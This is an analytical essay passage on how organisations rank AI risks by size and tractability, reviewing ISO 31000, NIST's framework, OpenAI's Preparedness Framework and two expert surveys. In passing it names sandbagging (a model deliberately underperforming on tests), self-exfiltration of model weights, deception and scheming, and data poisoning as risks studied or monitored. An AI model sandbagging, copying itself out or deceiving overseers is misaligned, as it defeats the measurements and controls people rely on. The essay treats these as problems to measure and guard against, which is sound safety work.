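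When two risks differ greatly in size, the ceiling can also settle which one to work on first. Removing 1% of a $20 billion expected loss saves $200 million, four times as much as eliminating a $50 million expected loss. To put the smaller problem first, someone would have to argue that the larger one is almost impossible to reduce or far more expensive to reduce.

Measuring total deaths consistently also makes it harder for different advocacy groups to count the same deaths. Before there were consistent estimates, groups campaigning against different childhood diseases each made their own claims, which added up to more deaths than the number of children who had died.

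The best argument for measuring a problem's size is that some problems have no remedy yet. Someone who works only from a list of existing remedies will miss these problems and keep improving what already exists. Suppose a research programme has a 5% chance of finding a remedy that removes half of a problem. The programme is worth $500 million if the problem's expected loss is $20 billion, and $1.25 million if the expected loss is $50 million. A funder may be wrong to assume the same chance of success for both, but without evidence about which is easier, it should look for a remedy where the loss is largest.

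In 1996 a World Health Organization committee on health research suggested dividing a disease's burden by what could remove it. Existing cost-effective treatments could remove one part if they reached more people, treatments that are still too expensive could remove another, and no existing treatment could remove the third. The same division would work for failure mode A, which has a 20% probability. Perhaps two percentage points would disappear if every company adopted a known fix, three would require a fix that is too slow or expensive to use, and fifteen would require something nobody has invented. A regulator might work on the first part, engineers on the second and researchers on the third.

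The size of a risk also matters when a company decides whether to release a product, because the company has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. The rules that organisations now use for AI cover both this kind of decision and decisions about which risks to work on, and it isn't always clear which kind a given sentence is about.

### ISO 31000

*Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It isn't specific to AI, but the 2026 survey of 272 experts and the American government's AI framework both used it. It defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to the standard, people usually express risk in terms of its sources, the possible events, their consequences and their likelihood.

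The standard separates assessing risks from treating them. In assessment, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them and then evaluates them by comparing the results with criteria it set beforehand. The analysis covers severity, probability and how well existing controls work. The organisation considers new remedies only afterwards, during risk treatment, when it chooses among them and plans how to carry them out.

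Organisations also consider costs at that later stage. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *3 Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks* (2019) describes choosing a treatment as balancing its potential benefits against costs, effort and the organisation's objectives. ISO also advises organisations to record a risk and keep reviewing it if they have no adequate treatment for it. An organisation that follows this advice won't conclude that a danger has gone away just because it can't do anything about it.

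The weak point is the step between evaluation and treatment. If a team evaluates 50 risks but considers treatments only for the ten largest, it has already set priorities by size and will miss even a very cheap remedy for the eleventh. The standard doesn't require teams to work this way, but a matrix with ten red entries encourages it. A team could avoid this by checking every risk on the list for an obvious cheap fix.

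ISO also warns that a control may not have the effect people intended or assumed. So a team that has bought a control shouldn't lower its risk estimate by the full amount promised until it has checked that the control works and that staff are using it.

ISO has circulated a committee draft of a third edition that will replace the 2018 one, and the comment period ended on 1 March 2026, according to *Risk management*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Several stages normally follow before publication.

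### NIST's framework for AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, and the other three run roughly from finding risks to dealing with them.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation considers both early, recording the likelihood and magnitude of each impact under the "map" function. Under the "measure" function, it chooses ways to track the risks it has found, starting with the most significant, and documents those it can't measure. NIST adds that a risk that can't be measured isn't necessarily high or low.

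The NIST AI Risk Management Framework covers remedies and resources mainly under its Manage function. Under one item, organisations should prioritise the treatment of risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods", as worded in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Under another, they should consider the resources needed to manage a risk and workable alternatives that don't use AI.

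NIST's list of factors is nearly right, but it omits how far a method would lower the risk. An organisation needs to know this, and "available" means only that the method exists. NIST also gives no rule for combining the factors, so two teams could follow the item faithfully and reach opposite conclusions. One might start with the largest risk that has any available method, and the other with the cheapest method.

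NIST gives different advice in *Framing Risk*, which tells organisations to prioritise policies and resources by the assessed level of risk and its potential impact. The highest risks should get the most urgent priority and the most thorough process. A team with A and B on its list would start with A under this advice, although the item under the Manage function would allow it to start with B.

Reading "most urgent" as a claim about attention reconciles the two. The largest risks deserve the most careful study, which may show that money is better spent elsewhere. But NIST mentions resources explicitly, so a manager could easily read the passage as "worst things first". It also warns against trying to eliminate all risk because that wastes scarce resources, which is again a point about slopes.

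NIST's rule for when to stop work on an AI system depends on the size of the risk, as it should. If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening, NIST says developers should stop building and deploying it until they can manage the risks well enough.

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. By August 2026 NIST was revising the framework. The instructions would change which harms the framework mentions, but not how an organisation should rank the harms it finds.

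### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

Companies that develop the most capable AI have their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities of AI models that could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
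- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the ability that closely track the potential for harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach the threshold.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or can't avoid it once the event has happened because there is no feasible way to put things right.

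OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes risks that meet these criteria as "a priority for us to prepare in advance". The severity criterion is a minimum, so a harm ten times worse than the threshold ranks no higher at this stage than one that just meets it. Probability hardly matters, since a risk needs only a plausible route to harm. The other criteria concern what people can do, though in different ways.

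Measurability is a kind of tractability, since it requires that testing be tractable. It makes sense as a condition for a system of thresholds, because OpenAI can't act when a model crosses a threshold if it can't tell that the model has crossed it. It would be a mistake to use measurability as a guide to which dangers are worst. OpenAI avoids the worst effects of this mistake by putting risks that fail a criterion into "research categories", where it works on understanding and measuring them.

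One of these categories is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. This would make every other ability harder to measure, so it would be odd to treat sandbagging as minor because it is hard to measure. OpenAI's approach is to find ways around it or assume the model has the highest ability it might plausibly have.

Nuclear weapons are also in the research group, partly because nobody can fully study the danger without access to classified information. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than those from radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it puts nuclear research first. It likewise tests whether models can help with biological weapons before it tests for chemical ones. In both cases it ranks by severity within a category it chose for other reasons.

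An irremediable harm may still be preventable. A virus that has started to spread may be impossible to stop, although a model could have prevented the outbreak by refusing to help make it. Irremediability increases L, the loss if the harm happens, which is a sound reason to spend more on prevention. OpenAI is therefore right to count it in favour of tracking a risk.

The criterion is less convincing as a reason to give a harm lower priority. A slow harm fails it if a feasible remedy exists, even if nobody is likely to use it. Suppose an AI system gradually did $300 billion of damage that a new law could have limited, but legislators never passed the law. Treating that harm as less pressing because it could have been remedied comes close to the first faulty inference, from "it is fixable" to "the risk is small".

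Persuasion may be a case of this. OpenAI tracked it as a risk in the first version of the framework but removed it in 2025, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risk doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society couldn't cope with persuasion at the highest level described in the earlier version, even with advance warning, and that a company needs to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

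Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, at least on tracking. If governments are better placed to reduce a risk, that is a reason for them to do more of the work, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. Governments would also have trouble responding to an ability that its developer had stopped measuring. OpenAI did say it would continue to study persuasion and investigate misuse outside the framework.

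Remedies matter much more once a risk is on the tracked list. OpenAI lists the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, finds safeguards for each, sets a standard for how well they must work and assesses the risk that remains. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The lack of a remedy therefore makes OpenAI more cautious, whereas a funder who ranked work purely by marginal value might move on to an easier problem. Both responses can be correct, because OpenAI controls whether the danger arises and an outside funder doesn't.

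One OpenAI clause does consider how much safeguards reduce risk. It notes that if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the baseline risk may rise and OpenAI's own safeguards can then reduce risk by less. OpenAI may then relax them, but only if that wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Baseline effort can also reduce how much further work achieves, but here the cause is another developer's carelessness. The conditions are needed because each developer could otherwise cite the others as a reason to do less.

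| | Severity | Probability | Available remedies | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | In risk analysis | In risk analysis | Existing controls in analysis, new ones at treatment | At treatment, as costs and effort |
| NIST | In map and measure, and again when setting priorities | Same as severity | In manage, as available methods | In manage, and in the warning against waste |
| OpenAI | A fixed minimum for tracking | A plausible route to harm, with no figure | Repair afterwards affects tracking; safeguards affect release and development | Not among the five criteria |

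### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document includes loss of control and harmful manipulation among its risks, so something close to persuasion is back in OpenAI's formal rules. A European code of practice, which names the risks that companies must assess, led OpenAI to include these risks when the five criteria had not.

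In August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warnings about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still relied on the 2025 version.

The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), shows more clearly than the framework how resources affect the work. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its best models and their largest training runs, and hadn't monitored all the other runs in which models used tools. For models above a certain level of ability, it has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this takes roughly 20%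 as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Starting with the riskiest activities was reasonable if monitoring cost about the same and worked equally well everywhere. Whether to extend monitoring to the other activities depended on how much harm this would prevent for that 20%, which OpenAI couldn't have learned from its list of the riskiest activities. When OpenAI moved paused work on Astra into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. Restarting that research early could help make all later work safer, even if it wasn't the most dangerous work to leave where it was.

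## What expert surveys of AI risk have measured

To use any of these rules, an organisation needs to know how likely each harm is and how much a remedy would reduce it. Most serious AI failure modes have happened rarely or never, so estimates come mostly from asking experts.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, researchers ask a panel of experts the same questions several times. The experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds on AI risks between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts estimated probabilities only for the risks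 they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study, says the experts were judging how likely each level was over the five years from 2025 to 2030.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy. Two million workers who each lost $50,000 in pay would reach the financial threshold without anybody dying. The researchers accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Two risks with the same probability of catastrophe may therefore have very different expected losses.

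The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The researchers kept the second description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the experts' answers. They acknowledge that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

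The estimate for the first scenario assumes business as usual. MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes this scenario as the current trajectory "without mitigation", which could easily be misread as meaning no safety work at all.

### Three rankings from the same answers

The table covers seven of the 24 risks and gives each one's rank among the seven in brackets. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

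| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (1) | 12% | 10 (1=) | 44% (4) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (2) | 12% | 9 (3) | 43% (5) |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (3) | 11% | 7 (5) | 39% (6) |
| Misalignment | about 17% (4=) | 9% | 8 (4) | 47% (2) |
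| Environmental harm | 17% (4=) | 12% | 5 (7) | 29% (7) |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (6) | 7% | 10 (1=) | 58% (1) |
| False information | 12.8% (7) | 7% | 6 (6) | 45% (3) |

The 17% for misalignment is the reported 9% plus the reported eight-point fall. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from an account of the study in the trade publication PPC Land, *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

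Competitive dynamics changes rank the most when we order the seven risks by how much mitigations reduce them instead of by probability. It is sixth by probability, but it has the largest proportional reduction and ties for the largest reduction in percentage points. Environmental harm drops from joint fourth to last. With mitigations in place, environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks are tied as the most likely of the seven to cause a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities drops from first to fourth when we rank by the share of the risk removed.

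Some of these risks are too close to rank with confidence. The researchers rounded the mitigated figures to whole percentages, so the share removed for dangerous capabilities could be anywhere from about 42% to 47%, a range that includes the central figures for misalignment, false information, and weapons and cyberattacks. The ranking by probability is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap.

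The study's headline ranking uses a fourth measure, mean severity, which is the average of harm levels numbered from 1 to 5. False information ranks fifth of the 24 on this measure, ahead of environmental harm, although its probability of catastrophe is lower. Each level covers losses roughly a hundred times larger than the level below, so mean severity is a poor guide to expected loss. A risk certain to do "substantial" damage of $10 million scores 3. A risk with equal chances of doing negligible damage and costing $100 billion also scores 3, but its expected loss is about 5,000 times larger.

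The experts may have overstated all the probabilities. They specialize in AI risk, and specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions have. People who are especially worried may also be more likely to join a panel like this. If every probability were twice as high as it should be, every fall in percentage points would be too, but the share of each risk removed would stay the same. The last column is therefore less affected by this kind of error than the others.

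The probabilities can't be added together because the risk categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. MIT Sloan reported that the researchers warned against combining the figures. The overlap also affects the falls in probability, since an agreement that slowed a race between companies would probably reduce several other risks in the table.

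### Why some risks fell further

The researchers gave three possible explanations for why the risks with higher probabilities generally fell by more percentage points:

- experts may think these risks are more tractable;
- mitigations may already be under way for them;
- a higher probability has more room to fall.

They concluded that their design "cannot distinguish these mechanisms".

The third explanation accounts for much of the table. If mitigations removed 45% of every risk, dangerous capabilities would fall by 10 points, weapons and cyberattacks by 9, misalignment by 8 and false information by 6, as they do in the table. The same percentage does not explain why competitive dynamics fell by 10 points instead of 7, or environmental harm by 5 instead of 8. Experts may well think racing is easier to reduce than the energy use of data centres, but different groups of experts rated the two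 risks, and the group for environmental harm was the smallest in the study.

Mitigations already under way could widen the gap between the two scenarios, because experts may count them in either one. Suppose a risk is 20% with today's safeguards, measures that companies have already planned would lower it to 15%, and new measures would lower it further to 12%. An expert who counts the planned measures as business as usual reports a fall of three percentage points, while one who counts them as pragmatic mitigations reports a fall of eight, even though they agree on how much each set of measures lowers the risk. Only three of those eight points come from the new measures.

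The phrase "cost-effective" is also a problem, because experts who imagine efforts that are worth their cost have already assumed some success before estimating any. If a risk had no cost-effective remedy, a careful expert would imagine no new effort and report no fall in the risk. The scenario also assumes that governments and companies make the effort, regardless of how likely that is, so the 7% for competitive dynamics is not a forecast. If there were a 30% chance that they made the effort, the overall estimate would be about 13.7%.

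Some of the experts' comments show that they read the scenario differently. Several who rated misalignment doubted that pragmatic measures would be enough, and one expected them to reduce the risk only slightly. Another objected to the idea of AI having goals. An expert on unequal performance asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them off transplant lists. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance wouldn't cover, removing the formula might not prevent all the deaths attributed to it.

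### Why the gap between scenarios isn't the slope

Even if all the experts had imagined the same efforts, the gap would measure the effect of a whole programme of unknown cost, not the effect of one more unit of effort.

Suppose pragmatic efforts on failure mode A would cost $5 billion and lower its probability from 20% to 12%, while pragmatic efforts on failure mode B would cost $20 million and lower its probability from 5% to 3.5%. A survey with these two scenarios would show a fall of 8 percentage points for A and 1.5 for B. But the average fall per $10 million would be 0.016 points for A and 0.75 for B, about 47 times as much.

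Adding the cost to the scenario would give the average reduction in risk per dollar, which can still mislead someone with a smaller budget. Suppose $1 billion would lower some risk from 20% to 10%. The first $100 million might remove eight of those ten percentage points, or none if the programme only works once it is complete. Experts would give the survey the same two numbers whichever of these they believed.

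The main limitation of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the paper acknowledges, is that the study did not ask how tractable each risk is or which mitigations would work. It therefore ranked risks by perceived danger, not by the costs and benefits of reducing them. The paper notes that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate may call for a different response from a moderate risk that is very easy to fix, and it proposes a separate Delphi study of mitigations.

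The study's wording is less careful elsewhere. The introduction describes ISO 31000 as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, which amounts to "worst things first". The conclusion offers the results as "a focused set of priorities" for researchers, policymakers and industry. The study's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents several experts' comments as views on "tractability", although the experts were explaining why some risks would remain high after mitigation. The description of an interactive chart, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, first describes the risks as ranked by how much mitigations reduce mean severity, then describes the same list as sorted by default by ratings for catastrophic harm.

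One part of the study came close to measuring tractability. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of organisation and people were for addressing each risk, and gave AI developers and governments the highest ratings. The definition of responsibility included having the skills and resources to address the risk, having a moral obligation to do so, and having helped to cause it. Because the experts gave one rating for all three, a high score could mean that a company can fix the problem or that it should be held accountable for having created it.

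The experts also chose the risks that concerned them most, up to three from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked only twentieth by mean severity. Perhaps they thought overreliance was neglected, easy to reduce, or more likely to affect people they knew. The survey didn't collect their reasons in a form that could separate these explanations, so "concern" can't be used to measure either probability or priority.

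### What $10 million of research would achieve

Joe O'Brien and colleagues came much closer to measuring a slope in *Expert Survey*, published in May 2025. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the areas they knew and gave their agreement with two statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree":

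- *Importance*: solving the area's main problems "and implementing the resulting solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on those problems.

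O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores for importance and tractability to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. The five highest were:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings (importance, tractability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3, 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3, 3 |
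| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4, 4 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9, 9 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4, 4 |

Tests, monitoring and forecasting scored well, and general theory about how machine learning works scored badly. This may partly reflect the word "measurable" in the definition of tractability, since two years of work can produce a finished test but may not produce measurable progress on a theory. A test also reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result. Respondents rated importance on the assumption that people would implement the solutions, so an area could score 5 even if no company would adopt its solutions.

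The survey's summary counts eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, although its table of such areas has nine. Six of the nine concern security:

- controlling who can access a model;
- securing the supply chain of software and hardware;
- preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems;
- protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour;
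- confidential computing, which isolates sensitive data while a computer is processing it;
- detecting modified models or poisoned training data.

The other three are understanding how language models reason, getting models to reveal what they know, and using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones.

Seven of the nine areas averaged 3 or more for tractability, where 3 means "neutral", and the lowest average was 2.75, so "not tractable" is too strong a description of these ratings. Understanding how language models reason is also among the survey's 15 most promising areas, because its perfect 5 for importance makes up for a 3.5 for tractability. Two of those 15 areas averaged below 4 for tractability, although O'Brien and colleagues had said that all 15 averaged at least 4 on both scales.

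They recommended coordinated programmes of more than $10 million, lasting two to five years, for the security areas. That makes sense if risk in these areas follows an S-shaped curve, so that a small grant achieves little. A government with $1 billion could then reasonably put access control first, while a foundation with $10 million could reasonably fund tests for hacking ability instead.

### How far to trust the promise scores

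The respondents gave 546 assessments, about five per area, and O'Brien and colleagues left out of the ranking 29 areas that had too few ratings. If one more expert had rated the importance of the top-ranked area, forecasting emergent abilities, a neutral 3, its average importance would have fallen from 5 to 4.5 and its promise from 21.25 to 19.13, level with fifth place.

Multiplying the scores is also questionable. Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense when their units cancel, but levels of agreement have no units. Everyone might strongly agree that solving either of two problems would significantly reduce the risk, so both would score 5, even if solving one would reduce it ten times as much as solving the other.

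The result depends on whether the scale starts at 0 or 1. An area that everyone thinks $10 million could not advance gets 1 for tractability, so it can still score 5 for promise if it is important enough. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, its promise score would be 0. The study of how language models reason would also fall below evaluation methodology, instead of ranking just above it as it does in the published results.

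Averaging experts' ratings before multiplying them can also hide disagreement. Suppose one expert rates an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5. Each expert's own product is 5, but both averages are 3, so the area gets a promise score of 9, which is higher than either expert's ratings imply.

The survey had no question about neglectedness, but a separate score would have counted neglect twice, because what a fixed $10 million achieves already depends on existing spending. However, respondents weren't told how much each area already received, and nobody knows whether they took it into account. When the survey was published, Coefficient Giving had already awarded $25 million for testing AI agents on realistic tasks and was planning to spend another $40 million across 21 research areas, including work on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The next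 $10 million might therefore have achieved less than respondents expected. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that dangerous-capability testing was still short of money, but the survey ratings alone can't establish that.

Experts may also overrate their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had published in each area, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. That could mean there are many good opportunities, or that researchers rarely say $10 million for their own field would be wasted. Because the responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check which areas the respondents worked in.

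One respondent warned that better forecasting of new abilities could also help developers build more capable AI, and that the harm from this might offset the safety benefit. Neither score reflects this effect, so the highest-ranked area could have a much lower marginal value than its score suggests, or a negative one.

### Separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness

A 2026 agenda for AI security keeps two lists of priorities instead of multiplying ratings into a single score. To write it, the research organisation RAND, the AI security company Irregular and writers from other organisations drew on more than 20 experts from AI companies, the wider industry, government and universities. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes one list of the ten most important priorities and another of the ten most cost-effective.

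The priorities listed as most cost-effective are mostly basic tools that the field lacks, such as shared resources, protocols for assessing security and practices for responding to incidents. Those listed as most important tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. Many of these are also among the hardest to carry out, and Irregular notes that no single organisation could take them all on.

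This broadly agrees with O'Brien's survey. Both groups of experts considered assessment methods a good use of limited money, and both listed confidential computing among the important problems that need more than a small grant. The agreement is only modest evidence, since both groups came from a fairly small field whose members read each other's work.

The cost-effectiveness list is the better starting point for a funder choosing its next grant. The importance list is more useful to a government planning a ten-year programme, because a government can pay for work that smaller funders can't and can look for cheaper ways to do it. Even the cost-effectiveness list goes out of date as people act on it.

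### Questions that would separate height from slope

A survey could measure both the size of a risk and the value of further work if it asked about both in the same units. For each failure mode, it would need to ask:

1. What is the probability of the harm by a stated date if present efforts continue? The question should list those efforts and what they cost, including measures that companies have already planned.
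2. How large would the loss be, in lives and in dollars, if the harm happened?
3. What would the probability be if somebody spent another $10 million on a named remedy? What if they spent $100 million, or $1 billion?
4. How likely is it that somebody else will pay for the remedy anyway?
5. Would the remedy increase any other risk, for example by bringing a release forward?

The first two answers give the risk level. The third gives points along the risk curve, so a funder can see whether the first $10 million has any effect or whether spending has to reach $1 billion first. That answer should allow for the chance that companies never adopt the remedy, which O'Brien's definition of importance left out. The fourth and fifth show how much of the improvement would be due to the funder.

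Small changes in probability are hard to estimate. An expert who can barely tell 20% from 25% has no useful opinion on whether $10 million would lower a risk from 20% to 19.9%. Experts may find it easier to estimate how many catastrophes the work would prevent out of every 1,000 that would otherwise happen. The answer would be 5 for failure mode A and 200 for B, a difference most people can recognize. Researchers would then multiply the fraction prevented by the probability from the first question.

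The survey should also ask how likely it is that the extra work would achieve nothing, because a 50% risk may be an average across cases where the harm is easy to avoid and cases where it can't be prevented.

Showing each expert all the budgets together encourages them to lower the probability a little for each larger budget, whatever they believe. To check for this, researchers could ask a third of the panel about a budget of $10 million, another third about $100 million and the rest about $1 billion. If all three groups reported the same reduction, their answers would reflect a general faith in research more than the effect of money.

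No single group of experts is likely to answer every question well. Forecasters with good track records could estimate the probabilities, engineers could estimate what a remedy would do, and people who run AI companies could say what it would take to adopt it. Respondents should also report which areas they work in, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for future surveys, so that researchers can compare experts' ratings of their own fields with outsiders' ratings.

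Asking experts all this about 24 risks at once would give them too much work. Saeri and colleagues avoided dividing their categories more finely because the experts already had so many ratings to give. In a first round, experts could give only probabilities and name any cheap remedy they know of. The second round could then cover the ten largest risks, plus any smaller risk for which somebody named a promising remedy.

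Some estimates of tractability are easier to test than forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody can check in time to guide the next grant. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area. A future survey could ask for forecasts of those indicators with and without a $10 million grant, and a funder could then award some grants by lottery among equally good applications. After two years, comparing funded and unfunded applicants would give a rough idea of how much the money had achieved and which experts had predicted it.
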